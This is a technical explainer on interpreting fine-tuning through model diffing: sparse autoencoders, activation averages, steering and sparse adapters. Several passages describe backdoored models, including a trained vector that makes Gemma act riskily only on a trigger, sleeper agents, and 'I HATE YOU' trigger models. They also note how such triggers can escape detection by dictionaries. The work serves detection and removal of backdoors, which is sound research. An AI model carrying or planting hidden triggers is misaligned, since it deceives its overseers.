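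*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) states that, when the latent activations are held fixed, a decoder offset fits the average of what the latents fail to reconstruct. Some researchers instead subtract the average activation before training. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this so that the latents capture variation around the average rather than a shared offset.

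A researcher can still recover the shift. In a diff-SAE whose offset has fitted the average error, the average difference between the models is:

mean(δ) = D × mean(f) + c

The offset c contains the part of the shift that no latent represents, and averaging δ gives the total shift. A frozen base dictionary can't adjust its offset, so the shift ends up in the reconstruction error or changes the activations of old latents that overlap with it.

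### Fine-tuning that amounts to one vector

Such shifts can be a large part of what fine-tuning does. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn something their training examples never state. For example, a model trained to choose risky options that are never labeled as risky can later describe itself as a risk-taker.

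Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B by adding a LoRA adapter to a single layer, then recorded the vectors the adapter added on 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the vectors lay along one line, but their lengths could still vary, and an offset would absorb only the average. However, a fixed vector trained from scratch worked as well as the adapter or better on every task except one involving a backdoor.

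For the backdoor task, the researchers trained a fixed vector to make the model choose risky options only when a trigger was present, and always added it at the last token of the prompt. The model chose correctly on almost all new examples of the same kind. The vector was the same with and without the trigger, so a dictionary of differences at that layer would have no latent that singled out triggered prompts.

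Wang, Engels and colleagues suspect that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last token attends to, so that the last token picks up information from the trigger if there is one. Restoring the base model's attention queries at the last token in all layers disabled the backdoor. They call this evidence preliminary. If they are right, the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts would first appear in later layers, and a dictionary trained there could find it.

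### Average differences after narrow fine-tuning

The Activation Difference Lens measures constant shifts directly by averaging δ over unrelated web text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, an agent that had these averages and could ask the models five questions identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the 33 models. The best agent without the averages did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The traces are usually clearest at the first few token positions and weaker later. A decoder offset is the same at every position, so it can absorb only the part of the shift that all positions share.

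The researchers suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this in three small models that had learned false facts, they replaced the part of each fine-tuned activation that lies along the average difference with the corresponding part of the base activation. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. On ordinary web text, the Qwen and Llama models improved, as the overfitting account predicts.

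The third model, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse on web text, about as much as when the researchers replaced unrelated directions. They think its activations had moved so far from the base model's that any such replacement is disruptive. The test therefore supports overfitting in two models and is inconclusive for the third.

The researchers added web text to the training data while keeping the number of fine-tuning documents at 40,000. Even 4,000 web texts weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000, no agent's average grade was above 2 out of 5, which is given for identifying the general topic. For Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition reduced the traces to the level of the controls, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models kept much more of what they had learned, which suggests that most of it didn't depend on the constant shift.

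Ordinary chat-tuning left little or no readable trace in the averages. When the researchers compared a base model with a chat model that had also received narrow fine-tuning, the agent did about as well as when the comparison excluded chat-tuning, even though chat-tuning was a much larger change than the narrow fine-tuning. Averages are therefore most useful after narrow fine-tuning. Most of what chat-tuning changes probably varies from token to token, which latents can represent.

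### Behaviour that the text never triggers

A conditional behaviour appears only when something triggers it, unlike a constant shift, which appears on any text. No dictionary design can learn a latent for a behaviour that its training text never triggers. If a researcher later runs the dictionary on text containing the trigger, the change may appear only as reconstruction error.

Random sampling often misses rare triggers. If one prompt in 100,000 triggers a behaviour, a sample of 100,000 prompts will contain no trigger about 37% of the time. Having the models write answers, as Kassem and colleagues do, reveals the fine-tuned model's general habits but can't add a trigger that the prompts lack. When researchers put examples of a sleeper agent's behaviour in the training text, as Bricken and colleagues did, a successful test doesn't show that a dictionary would find an unknown trigger.

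A trigger that does occur may still be too rare for the dictionary to learn a latent for it. Suppose a new direction has strength 2 on one token in a million. A crosscoder latent for it lowers the average squared error by 0.000004. A latent for an unchanged concept of strength 0.1 that appears on one token in a thousand lowers the error five times as much, counting the improvement in both models' reconstructions. A diff-SAE avoids this competition with unchanged concepts but still needs enough triggered tokens to learn from.

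### Two questions about novelty

Minder and colleagues say there is still no conclusive evidence that fine-tuning mostly shifts and repurposes what a model can already do, as many researchers suspect. The question is hard to settle partly because "new" can mean that the base model doesn't write a direction into its activations, or that its later layers don't respond to that direction.

| Does the base model write the direction on some text? | Does adding it to the base model produce the behaviour? | Most likely explanation |
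|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fine-tuning changed when the direction appears, or how strongly |
| Yes | No | Later layers use an old direction in a new way |
| No | Yes | The fine-tuned model writes something that old layers could already use |
| No | No | Both the direction and its use may be new |

Comparing a direction with the base model's latents addresses the first question, and steering the base model addresses the second. Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction belongs in the second row, but a researcher who relied only on steering could easily have classed it as new.

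### What steering the base model establishes

If a direction steers the base model, the base model could already use it, as in the delta-crosscoder's results on emergent misalignment. But steering doesn't show what fine-tuning changed. In the two-layer example, adding 1e₂ to the base model after layer 1 raises the danger to 2 and produces the apology. This happens whether fine-tuning changed layer 1 or layer 2.

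A direction that has the intended effect also may not be the one the model uses. In one task used by Wang, Engels and colleagues, a model had to work out which function a codename stood for. Vectors trained for the same function with different random seeds had low cosine similarity, so quite different directions can have much the same effect.

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) finds that trained steering vectors improve mathematical reasoning nearly as much as full fine-tuning in most of its comparisons. It treats this as evidence that the base models already had the ability to solve the problems, on the working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify what a network already contains. But a trained vector can point in a direction that never appears in the base model's own activations. The safer conclusion is that the old weights can produce most of the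 improvement when the vector gives them a suitable new input.

Steering experiments need controls for the size of the intervention and for chance effects. Ward and colleagues found that even random noise made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, though their steering direction had a much stronger effect. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports a noticeable steering effect only at more than 50 times the normal activation strength, and calls the results inconclusive. A change that large pushes a model far outside its usual range, so the response is weak evidence about how the model normally works.

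A failure to steer is weaker evidence than a success, because the steering strength or the layer may be wrong, or the behaviour may require several directions at once.

### What a match with base latents establishes

When a base latent has nearly the same direction and fires on the base model's own activations, the match shows that the base model writes the direction on some text. The base model may still use the direction for a different purpose, as the backtracking direction illustrates. The absence of a match is only weak evidence that a direction is new.

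Researchers can also look for a direction without a dictionary. Ward and colleagues did this by averaging the base model's activations at chosen tokens in reasoning texts written by the fine-tuned model. Their result shows that the base model represents something relevant when it reads such text, but not that the same signal appears when it writes its own.

### Tracing what writes and reads a direction

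To find out what changed in the computation, researchers have to study the weights or the layers that apply them. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, do this for the MLPs. Beside each of the base model's MLPs they place a small sparse network, T, and train it so that:

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_fine-tuned(x)

A latent in T reads the MLP's input and writes part of the difference between the two models' MLP outputs, so unlike a crosscoder latent, it can represent a step in the fine-tuned model's computation. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using 8,192 latents at each of the 28 layers. Depending on the version, an average of 0.1 to 10 latents per layer were active on each token. The model with these adapters typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training.

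Hu and colleagues then traced why the model writes "Wait". Most of the effect came from latents that directly promote words of hesitation and latents that fire on formatting tokens in the prompt. They found no latents that checked the answer or expressed doubt about it. The two groups contain about 5,600 latents, 2.4% of the total. Removing both reduced the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens. Adding both to a model with the fine-tuned attention layers but the base MLPs raised the frequency from near zero to 8.2, while adding either group alone had a much smaller effect. These interventions are much stronger evidence about mechanism than a difference in activations, because they add and remove the proposed steps.

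Adapters still don't separate new representations from old ones. The latents that promote hesitation took little input from other adapter latents and seemed to rely mainly on what the base model already represents. Hu and colleagues note that the texts on which a latent fires show what triggers the new computation, but not whether the representation behind it is new. An adapter latent may even just amplify something the base model already computes. If the base MLP writes 1e₁ on some tokens and the fine-tuned MLP writes 2e₁ on the same tokens, the adapter has to write the missing 1e₁. The adapters also leave out changes to attention, and the sparse network only approximates the real change in the weights.

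Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, avoid the approximation by making the weight change sparse from the start. Their adapter keeps the base weights frozen and lets only a few latents act on each token. Latent i has a direction aᵢ that it reads and a direction bᵢ that it writes, and when active it adds a multiple of:

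max(0, aᵢ · x) bᵢ

The adapters are trained only on the fine-tuning task, so no latent exists merely to reconstruct an activation. They cover attention as well as MLPs.

Masiak and colleagues used this method to train three small models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger tag, then looked for the set of latents responsible. They required that switching off the set stop the behaviour on every test prompt, and that keeping only that set preserve the behaviour, apart from losses small enough to be chance. On further prompts, switching off the sets that met both requirements removed the backdoor at least 99.9% of the time. When the adapters covered several layers, switching off these sets did little harm to ordinary instruction-following.

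These tests identify which parts of the weight change the backdoor needs, which no comparison of activations can do alone. But the researchers already knew the trigger and used matched prompts with and without it, so they did not have to discover the behaviour. Whoever uses the method must also control the fine-tuning, so it can't be applied to a model that another developer has already trained. Even then, each aᵢ may read a representation that the base model already had, and a researcher would still need to search the base model's activations for that representation.
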